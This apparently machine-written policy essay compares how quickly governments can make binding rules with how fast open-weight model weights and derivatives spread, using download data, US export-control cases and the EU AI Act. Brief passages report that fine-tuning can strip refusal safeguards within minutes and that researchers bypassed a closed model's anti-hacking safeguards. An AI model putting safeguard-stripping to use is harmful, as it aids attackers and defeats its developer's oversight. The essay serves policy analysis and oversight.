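# Regulatory response time and the speed of open-weight AI release

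## What is an open-weight release, and why does timing matter?

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released models this way. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back, and anyone with a copy can change how the model behaves. A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from becoming widely available therefore has to act before publication. Binding rules usually take a long time to make, so a model may be released before a rule that would have prevented its release takes effect.

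### Weights, and what publishing them hands over

A language model produces text by putting its input through billions of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers, called weights, that the model uses in these calculations. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes weights as the parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training takes a great deal of computing, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review advised by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training without paying for it again.

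The recipient can run the model on a private computer or a rented server, study it, alter it and pass it on. The recipient usually cannot rebuild it from scratch, because most developers withhold the training data and training code. Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to the more common "open source" partly for this reason, and partly because open-source software comes with few conditions on use, whereas Meta attaches a restrictive licence to its Llama models. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such licences have much force in practice and regard possession of the weights as the more pressing concern for policy.

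Having a model's weights does not guarantee being able to run it, though, especially if the model is large. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips cost about $200,000 before servers, and eight are enough only for a version of the model with its numbers stored at reduced precision. Renting chips avoids most of the upfront cost, and the small versions of DeepSeek's R1 model can run on a personal computer.

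Altering released weights produces a derivative model. One method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, and it takes much less data and computing than the original training. A developer might fine-tune a model to handle a minority language or draft legal documents. Other developers compress a model so that it fits on cheaper hardware, or merge two models into one.

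Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and researchers have tried to make those refusals resist tampering. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo the current methods. In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data was over ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. But developers have to do this before training the model, so it can't protect a model that has already been released. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that users can also damage safety training by accident while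 fine-tuning for something else.

### What the developer of a closed model keeps

A closed model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or a partner, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Bengio and colleagues set out a seven-level scale of access, from models that no outsider can query to models whose weights, data and code carry no restrictions. One of the closed levels lets customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights.

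Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer or its partner controls. The developer can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and close the accounts responsible. A fix on the server reaches every user at once. If someone discovers an unexpected capability after launch, the developer can take the model offline. The publisher of an open-weight model can offer a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it and can see little of what people do with the old one.

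Users still find ways past the filters on closed models, and a thief who copied the weights would have much the same thing as the recipient of an open release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, though they report research suggesting that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Unless the weights are stolen, the developer of a closed model can respond to a failure, and its response reaches every user.

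### Why people want open weights anyway

Much of the appeal of open weights is that users don't have to depend on the developer. A clinic that runs a model on its own hardware does not have to send patients' records to another company. It can keep using the version it has tested for as long as it likes, because no supplier can alter the model or shut it down. Solaiman and colleagues add that local use has a high initial cost but can be cheaper in the long run. Researchers with the weights can examine a model's inner workings and test it in ways that a hosted service does not allow, and having more people examine it makes it more likely that someone will find its flaws. Bengio and colleagues consider open weights critical for including communities that could never afford to train a leading model in AI development. Nobody has a good estimate of what these benefits are worth. Özcan and colleagues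 found few studies of the economics of open-weight models and had to infer a value from research on open science and open-source software.

The risks come from the same features as the benefits. Criminals can use a model as privately as a clinic can, and the freedom to adapt a model includes removing its refusals. How much danger a release adds depends on what people could already get elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk, and they warn that a series of releases can each add a little and together add a lot.

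Commey (2026) models the comparison mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can often obtain a substitute for a withheld model by theft, imitation or purchase, while defenders with few resources, such as independent software maintainers, often cannot. In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). The value a release adds for each group is that chance multiplied by the capability's usefulness to the group. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, the adversaries have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders a 50 per cent chance. If the capability is equally useful to both, release therefore helps the defenders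 more.

These rates are assumed, not measured, and the result leaves out a third group. Opportunists who have no other way to get the capability would gain nearly all of it from a release. Commey also applies a separate penalty to open release because nobody can recall the copies. Depending on the inputs, any of the model's four policies can come out best, from closed access to weights with minimal restrictions. I think this limits everything that follows about speed, because a government may be wrong to stop a release even when it can do so in time.

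### An older worry about law and technology

Lawyers were discussing the timing of regulation long before AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for technology that moves faster than the institutions meant to govern it (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant argues that the gap is widening because technologies are developing faster while legislatures are gridlocked and regulation and the courts move slowly. As a result, some problems fall under rules that no longer fit them, and others get no meaningful oversight.

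Better drafting does not stop law from falling behind technology. In 2007, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses examined techniques for writing technology-neutral laws and found that such laws may deal properly with existing technologies but fail once technology changes. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, Marchant argues for soft law, meaning standards and codes that set expectations without legal force, though he concedes that it is far from perfect. Soft law is particularly weak for open weights, because a single developer who ignores the standards can release a model to everyone.

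David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge used the motor car as an example. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

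Faster legislatures would reduce the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because even a fast legislature in 1908 would not have known what to prohibit. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as compounding the Collingridge dilemma in AI policy. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem as an "evidence dilemma," in which early action may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

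The historical record is better than either idea suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that rules often arrived late and then caught up. For example, industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. But the article counts catching up as success only where there is no sudden environmental collapse or irreversible change in the meantime.

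### What irreversibility adds

An open-weight release does not meet that condition. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, and AISI notes that halting downloads can slow its spread. Many casual users will never look for another copy, but a determined user can get one from somebody who kept the file. Derivatives make it even harder to track down every copy, and *The Moral Check* (2026) counts takedowns among the after-the-fact measures that cannot recover derivatives nobody monitors.

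The pacing problem can have longer-lasting effects when model weights are released openly. If a rule on car exhausts comes late, society suffers the pollution of the intervening years, but the rule then starts to work as older cars wear out. Harm from a released model can continue after a rule is in force because the files don't wear out.

Open-weight release also changes the Collingridge dilemma. In Collingridge's account, a technology becomes harder to control gradually, as industries and habits grow up around it. A developer that publishes weights loses most of its control in the short time the file takes to spread, before any industry has formed around it. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision the "control cost", and he favoured decisions that keep it low. A developer cannot recover every copy of a published file, however much it spends. Withholding a model is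 easier to correct because the developer can release it later, although defenders who needed the model will not recover the lost time.

### Four intervals and one condition

*Spread time* runs from publication until enough independent copies exist that removal no longer works. The end point is a little vague, because removal stops working against a determined person sooner than against a casual one. But spread time is short compared with the time any ordinary law takes.

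*Response time* is the time from the first evidence of a danger until a rule binds developers. It is the sum of the time it takes somebody to detect the danger, a government to decide to act, officials to write and adopt the rule, and developers to comply.

The *open-closed lag* is the number of months between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this lag for hacking skills by finding earlier closed models that perform about as well as a new open-weight model and counting the months between their releases.

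*Warning time* is the time between a credible sign that a dangerous open-weight release is coming and the release itself. If the sign is that a closed model has shown the dangerous capability for the first time, warning time equals the open-closed lag. It is shorter if nobody tests the closed model until months after its launch, and longer if forecasters predict the capability before any model has it.

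A rule can prevent a release only if its response time is shorter than the warning time. Both times must be measured from the same warning sign, so if officials overlook the sign for three months, those months count as response time. The rule must also cover the model and bind its developer, who may be in another country. After publication, an order to remove the file has to arrive within the spread time.

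An invented example shows how the intervals fit together.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tests show that a new closed model can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's network. Its developer adds a filter the same week. |
| 2 | Government testers confirm the result. |
| 4 | Ministers decide to bar the publication of weights with this capability. |
| 9 | A second developer publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. Thousands of people have copies within days. |
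| 13 | The government adopts the rule. |
| 16 | The compliance period ends and the rule binds developers. |
| 20 | A third developer finishes a stronger model and has to keep its weights private. |

The warning time here is nine months and the response time is sixteen (two for detection, two for the decision, nine for rule-making and three for compliance), so the rule comes seven months too late for the second developer's model. Even halving the rule-making time would have brought the rule into force only after eleven and a half months, too late for a release at month 9. The government would have had to save more than seven months across the four stages, or let an earlier sign of danger trigger the rule. The rule does apply to the third developer, but the model from month 9 stays in circulation, along with any derivatives people have made from it in the meantime.

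## How fast do released weights and their derivatives spread?

People download a popular open-weight model within hours of its release. Compressed and retrained versions follow over the next few days, and most downloads come in the weeks and months after that. Spread time depends mainly on the first hours, because removal stops working once a modest number of people have the file, which happens long before the model is widely used.

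### The first hours

Some of the best evidence comes from WizardLM-2, a family of language models that researchers at Microsoft announced on 15 April 2024. They put two of its three sizes on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and Microsoft deleted them a few hours later. In a notice dated 16 April, which Android Authority reproduced, the developers apologised for having "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that Microsoft required before release.

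By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. 404 Media judged in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet. OctoAI, which ran open models on its own servers for customers, was still offering the model to the public when its staff wrote that Microsoft had withdrawn it "almost as fast as OctoAI could get it launched".

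The developers, who go by WizardLM on Hugging Face, had released both sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to re-upload the files and gives the publisher no general right to withdraw that permission. They had promised to release the third size, with 70 billion weights, in the following days. Microsoft could still hold it back for testing because nobody outside the company had the file.

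Commercial hosts can now offer a new model on the day it comes out. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out on Hugging Face and on NVIDIA's own hosted service on the same day, 23 April 2026. People without the hardware to store or run the model could therefore use it on the first day.

### The first days and the first week

Meta's LLaMA is an older case, from a time when developers often tried to share weights only with researchers. On 24 February 2023 Meta invited researchers to apply for the model under a noncommercial licence. A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a torrent of it on the 4chan forum, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. gHacks' *Brace for impact* includes a post from 4 March, the day after the leak, in which a user named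 David Rose wrote that he had finished the download and was running the 7-billion-weight version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics-card memory.

Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. One user ran the largest version, with 65 billion weights, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a MacBook.

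DeepSeek released R1's weights openly in January 2025, and a Hugging Face user who posts as fdaudens tracked the downloads and derivatives. After seven days, DeepSeek's eight original models had 540,000 downloads, while more than 550 derivatives published by other people had a combined 2.5 million. By 2 February, the originals had 2 million downloads, and there were more than 800 derivatives with over 6 million. Derivatives thus accounted for about four-fifths of all downloads in the first week and about three-quarters by early February.

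In the first week, people concentrated on quantised versions of R1, which are copies compressed by storing each weight with fewer digits. A quantised copy usually behaves much like the original, so the 550 derivatives are better evidence of how quickly people made R1 easier to run than of how many versions changed what it does.

Newer releases have had similar numbers of downloads in their first week. Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, reached about 2 million in its first week, according to AINews' *Gemma 4 crosses 2 million downloads*. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a much larger model, on 4 September 2026. It had about 410,000 downloads after roughly a week, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models.

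First-week counts of derivatives are harder to find for 2026. The nearest figure for Gemma 4 is almost 1,500 community models within a few weeks of launch. It comes from PulseAugur's *Google's Gemma 4 model sees 50M downloads and 1500 community models*, a machine-written summary of a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, so it deserves some caution. Alibaba's Qwen models gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year, according to an August 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. That is about 1,260 to 1,470 a week across all Qwen models, old and new.

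Versions with the safeguards removed also appear quickly, probably within days. AISI found that a few minutes of further training can undo current safeguards, so the work itself causes little delay. Anyone able to publish a retrained version in the first week could also publish an unrestricted one that week. However, dated records of unrestricted versions are scarce, so the estimate of days is an inference from how fast other derivatives appear.

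### After the first week

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to describe the whole course of a model's adoption with one equation. They borrowed it from research on how scientific papers collect citations, on the theory that an open model, like a paper, attracts a burst of interest that then fades. If c(t) is the number of fine-tuned versions that exist t months after release, then

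c(t) = m(e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The paper sets the scaling factor m to 1, which leaves three parameters to estimate for each model. Fitness, λ, determines the eventual total, since c(t) approaches e^λ − 1 as Φ approaches 1. Immediacy, μ, determines how soon the growth comes, and longevity, σ, determines how long it lasts.

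A model with λ = 7 and μ = 1 will have 32 fine-tuned versions after 2.7 months and about 1,096 eventually. If σ is 0.5, the number then grows quickly, to about 930 by 7.4 months, compared with only about 125 if σ is 2.

Bhandari and colleagues counted the fine-tuned models that appeared on Hugging Face each month after a base model's release. They identified these models by tags and names, so they missed some that uploaders had labelled badly. They left out early models such as GPT-2, which reached the site long after their original release. Hugging Face publishes only running totals of downloads, so the team began recording them daily in September 2024.

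Of 4,121 base models, 52 accounted for 80 per cent of the fine-tuned versions, and 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80 per cent of downloads. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose steeply at launch and began to flatten after several weeks, which the paper attributes to the arrival of better alternatives.

The equation fitted most models reasonably well, but it failed outright for ten of the fifty models with the most fine-tuned versions. The paper attributes this to irregular growth. All ten were also released in the second half of 2024, so there were few months of data to fit. The equation also fitted downloads of older models badly, because there were no figures for the period just after launch, which heavily affects the shape of the curve.

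The study's forecasts are much worse than its fits. From 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues expected R1 to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of release. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 leading open models, put R1's total at 24.8 million on 23 May 2026, which was less than a fiftieth of the forecast after sixteen months. Some of the fitted values are just as implausible. The λ of 21.2 for Qwen1.5-0.5B, a very small Alibaba model, would imply that it eventually has 1.7 billion fine-tuned versions. The study is useful for understanding the general shape of adoption, but a government could not use it to predict how far a particular model will spread.

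Even the shape has exceptions. Lambert and Brand recorded cumulative downloads at fixed intervals after release:

| Model | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 822,000 | 2.1m | 5.0m | 12.7m | not yet reached |
| GLM-5 | 362,000 | 759,000 | 4.4m | 6.6m | 8.1m |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100,000 | 463,000 | 1.4m | 5.6m | 10.4m |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 93,000 | 195,000 | 246,000 | 323,000 | 372,000 |

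Downloads of MiniMax M2.1 followed the expected pattern of a quick rise and a long plateau. GLM-5's downloads also flattened, but later. They averaged about 52,000 a day in the first week, 228,000 a day between days 14 and 30, and 50,000 a day in the third month. Downloads of Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5 were still accelerating at the end of the data.

Hugging Face (2026) reports in its spring review of the site that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. An average across models can look quite different from the record of a few successful ones, because about half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Successful models are also built into other people's software, which may download the same file repeatedly.

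### Families of derivatives

People make derivatives of derivatives, and the resulting families can be large. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees through 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with about 3 million recorded links between parent and child models. Those links cover fine-tuning, merging, quantising and adapters (small add-on files that change how a model behaves).

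Most downloads are still of original models or their direct derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models two or more steps removed from their ancestor.

Counts of a model family's derivatives vary by source. Hugging Face's spring review counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. By August, Hugging Face's count was 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*. Lambert and Brand exclude copies repackaged for home computers and models with five or fewer downloads.

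Tracing a model family also gets harder as it grows. Laufer and colleagues found that model descriptions get shorter further down the family tree and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Many people who make derivatives work alone. According to Hugging Face, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, and these developers mostly compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models.

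### Having a copy and being able to run it

Downloading one copy of the largest models generally takes hours because the files are so big. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 865 gigabytes and the smaller V4-Flash is 160 (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Over a connection of one gigabit per second, V4-Pro takes almost two hours to download and V4-Flash about 21 minutes. At a tenth of that speed, they take about 19 hours and three and a half hours.

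Running V4-Pro is harder than downloading it. The eight H100 chips that Solaiman and colleagues priced at about $200,000 have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, too little to hold the model. Costs like these help explain why models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75 per cent of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. R1, the most downloaded of the very large models, had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 152.4 million for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models, relatively few people will be able to run those models at home at first.

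Compression weakens this protection. In July 2026 the company Prism ML released Bonsai-27B, which stores 27 billion weights in 3.9 gigabytes instead of the 54 needed in the standard format. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a report compiled from Hugging Face data, says that Bonsai-27B keeps about 90 per cent of the full-size model's benchmark scores and runs on a laptop. The same report lists 1.79 million downloads for the official compressed version of Ornith, a coding model, and 1.14 million for the original. Developers often publish compressed copies themselves, as Tencent did for its Hy3 model within eleven days of release.

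People without the hardware to run a model can also use it through a host, which can cut off its customers just as the developer of a closed model can. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion weights, in December 2025. By January it accounted for 27.2 per cent of the open-model text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hosted models. Lambert and Brand note that its Hugging Face downloads did not reflect this use.

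Hardware therefore slows the use of a model more than its spread. Someone who can't run V4-Pro today can store it until chips become cheaper or someone else compresses it, without needing another release from the developer.

Licences also have only a partial effect. Meta's noncommercial terms did not prevent the LLaMA leak, although companies that worry about lawsuits may take such terms more seriously than anonymous users do. Many recent releases do not restrict redistribution. DeepSeek chose the permissive MIT licence for V4, and Google's *Gemma 4* announcement specifies Apache 2.0. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose licences include acceptable-use rules made up a growing share of downloads. Within model families, though, Laufer and colleagues found that licences tended to shift from restrictive commercial terms on parent models to more permissive or share-alike terms on their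 descendants.

### What a download count measures

Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files. Lambert and Brand explain that this includes requests from automated tools, and that software tests and repeated fetching inflate the totals, especially for small models. One person can account for many downloads. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* adds that fetching a whole folder, or a model in certain formats, can count as several downloads.

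The count also misses the many copies that move through torrents, private disks and other sites such as ModelScope, a Chinese platform. A company may download a model once, store it on its own servers and offer it to thousands of customers.

Alibaba and Google report more downloads than Hugging Face counts for them, so their totals don't establish how fast the models spread. Alibaba told reporters that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026), while Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion for the year to mid-August. Google's total for Gemma rose by 600 million, from 400 million in April to a billion on 20 August, while Hugging Face recorded 418 million downloads for Google in 2026. Either a large share of Gemma downloads happens outside Hugging Face or Google counts them differently.

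### When removal stops working

Released weights can be removed from circulation only if everyone who holds a copy deletes it. If each holder decides independently and has a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all n comply is 0.9^n, which is 59 per cent for five holders, 12 per cent for twenty and 0.5 per cent for fifty. Under these assumptions, removal is practically hopeless once fifty holders have lasting copies, even though most would cooperate.

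Nobody measures lasting copies directly, but we can roughly estimate from first-week downloads how long a model takes to reach fifty lasting copies. We assume that one download in a hundred leaves a separate person with a complete copy, and that downloads arrive evenly through the week. The first four download figures below come from Lambert and Brand, and the last, for a model developed by IFM, comes from Interconnects.

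| Model | Downloads in the first week | Time to fifty lasting copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 822,000 | 1 hour |
| GLM-5 | 362,000 | 2.3 hours |
| GLM-4.7 | 39,000 | 22 hours |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25,000 | 34 hours |
| K2-Horizon-375B | about 1,200 | 29 days |

The one-in-a-hundred share is a guess. If the true share is one in a thousand, every time in the table becomes ten times longer, and GLM-5's rises to almost a day. The times also exclude transferring the file, and first-day downloads may be well above or below the weekly average.

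On these assumptions, "hours" is the right estimate for a prominent release, too short for a weaker launch from a known developer, and far too short for a model that hardly anyone has noticed. A developer who finds a fault in an obscure model on the first day may well be able to withdraw it before anyone copies it. News coverage probably misses such cases because they are not very newsworthy.

That is little comfort if a model is known to be dangerous, because publicity about the danger would give people a reason to save a copy. Removal can also fail before a model is widely adopted. GLM-5 would have had its fifty lasting copies after about 5,000 downloads, 0.06 per cent of the number it reached in ninety days.

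## How long does a government take to make a binding rule?

A government usually takes years to make a general rule, but it can issue an order to a single company in a day. The European Union took more than four years to get from a proposed AI law to its first duties for developers of general-purpose models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to switch off two closed models about a day after officials heard of a problem. The department could act this quickly because it skipped steps required for a general rule and because Anthropic had control over the models, which the publisher of an open-weight model gives up.

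### What takes time at each stage

Detection depends on someone testing a model and reporting the results to the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 in July, according to the National Law Review. The models had come out in late April and mid-June, so the assessments came within weeks, which is quick for a government but slower than the hours it takes a popular open-weight model to spread.

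Officials then have to decide that the danger is serious and choose a legal power to use against it. Departments often disagree. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, announced a rule on foreign companies' remote use of advanced AI chips. BIS credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

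During rule-making, officials turn the decision into legal text, other departments review it, and the public can usually comment. Companies then get a compliance period to change what they do. Under the November rule, for example, data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries have 90 days to get a licence.

These stages don't always happen once and in order. A new administration can reopen a decision after its predecessor has finished writing the rule, and legislators can expand a bill they are already debating to cover a new danger.

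### How a US agency makes a rule

Most US regulations go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments. It then considers the comments and publishes a final version with its reasons. The White House reviews significant rules twice, before the proposal and before the final version.

The waiting periods for a major rule can add up to 300 days, or about ten months. The two White House reviews can last 90 days each, agencies often allow 60 days for comments, and the rule usually can't take effect until 60 days after publication. This total doesn't include the time officials spend writing the rule or answering comments.

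The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long the whole process took for sixteen case-study rules in a 2009 report. The average was about four years, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Sixteen cases are too few to give a reliable average for all federal rules, but even the fastest took longer than the nine months of warning in the invented hospital example.

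Agencies must also send each rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject the rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision on export controls.

An agency can save time by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before or while the public comments on it. The agency may revise the rule later, but companies have to follow it in the meantime. Agencies normally need a good reason, such as an emergency, to issue a rule this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has more freedom because Congress exempted export controls from the usual comment requirement.

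Making a rule this quickly gives companies more reason to fight it afterwards, because they have had no chance to change it. When BIS used an interim final rule for AI chips and models in January 2025, Jason Oxman, the head of a technology trade group, complained that the government was rushing a complex rule without properly consulting industry. He asked the incoming administration to withdraw it, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

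### A rule that nobody enforced

Oxman was objecting to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. It required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted open ones. The rule took legal effect the same day. Exporters had to comply with most of it by 15 May, when the 120-day comment period also ended, and with the rest by January 2026.

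On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The new requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Despite its title, the announcement did not rescind the rule, because a press release can't remove a regulation. GAO confirmed a year later that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, so Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

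The Diffusion Rule shows why the date a rule takes legal effect is a poor measure of response time. BIS's control on closed-model weights took effect in January 2025, but no exporter ever had to comply with it. Although issuing it as an interim final rule saved months of rule-making, the four months BIS allowed for compliance were long enough for a new administration to reverse the decision.

Replacing the rule has taken much longer. Commerce promised a replacement in the May 2025 announcement and sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026. On 13 March, the department withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). It then planned to issue the replacement by the end of September but missed that date.

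BIS released the rule in mid-November, and it was scheduled to be published and take effect on 19 November, according to the National Law Review (2026). It formally removes the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and puts new limits on remote access to chips. The public has 60 days after publication to comment.

This was another interim final rule, so no comment period delayed it, yet it came eighteen months after Commerce promised it. The delay came before publication, while officials decided what they wanted and got other departments to agree. A government that wants to respond faster therefore can't rely on cutting the comment period.

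### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The two institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after it was proposed. Almost eight of those months came after the political agreement.

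The law applies in stages. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year after the law entered into force. They include keeping technical documentation and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing serious risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including by fining developers, on 2 August 2026. The Act gave developers until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

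The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, as chatbots such as ChatGPT made the technology much more prominent. If the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the first sign of the problem, the duties took effect 32 months later and the power to enforce them 44 months later. The EU would probably have taken longer without an existing bill to amend, because it would first have had to prepare and propose one.

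The EU and US cases went wrong at different points. The EU spent most of its time getting three institutions to agree on a text and letting companies prepare, but one change of government can't easily undo the resulting law. BIS could put the Diffusion Rule into effect much faster, but the next administration could drop it in a day.

### The letter to Anthropic

The fastest case began on Tuesday 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

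Anthropic had told government officials about Fable's release several times beforehand and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had also worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers for weeks before the launch to look for ways around Fable's safeguards.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past some of those safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing an unspecified threat to national security.

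Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. An is-informed letter imposes an export licence requirement on one company and takes effect immediately. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could let any foreign nationals use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

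The government made its demand on Friday afternoon, less than a day after Amazon's call. It issued the letter a little over four hours later, and Anthropic took less than five hours to comply. Detection took the longest, because Amazon's warning came two days after the launch.

BIS had used the same instrument before. In April 2025 it sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring licences to export its H20 chips to China, and the public learned of it from the company's filing with financial regulators. Such a letter needs no comment period. It also needs less agreement inside the government, as Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve is-informed letters, and the June letter had no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

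In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos without a licence. He kept the controls for everyone else, and the letter did not restore access to Fable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Fable returned the next day. Mythos remained available only to a limited set of organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

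### Was the danger real?

The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the researchers had got Fable to find a few minor software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. It later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

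Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, also thought the response was out of proportion. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself, but the first letter included no details of the concern.

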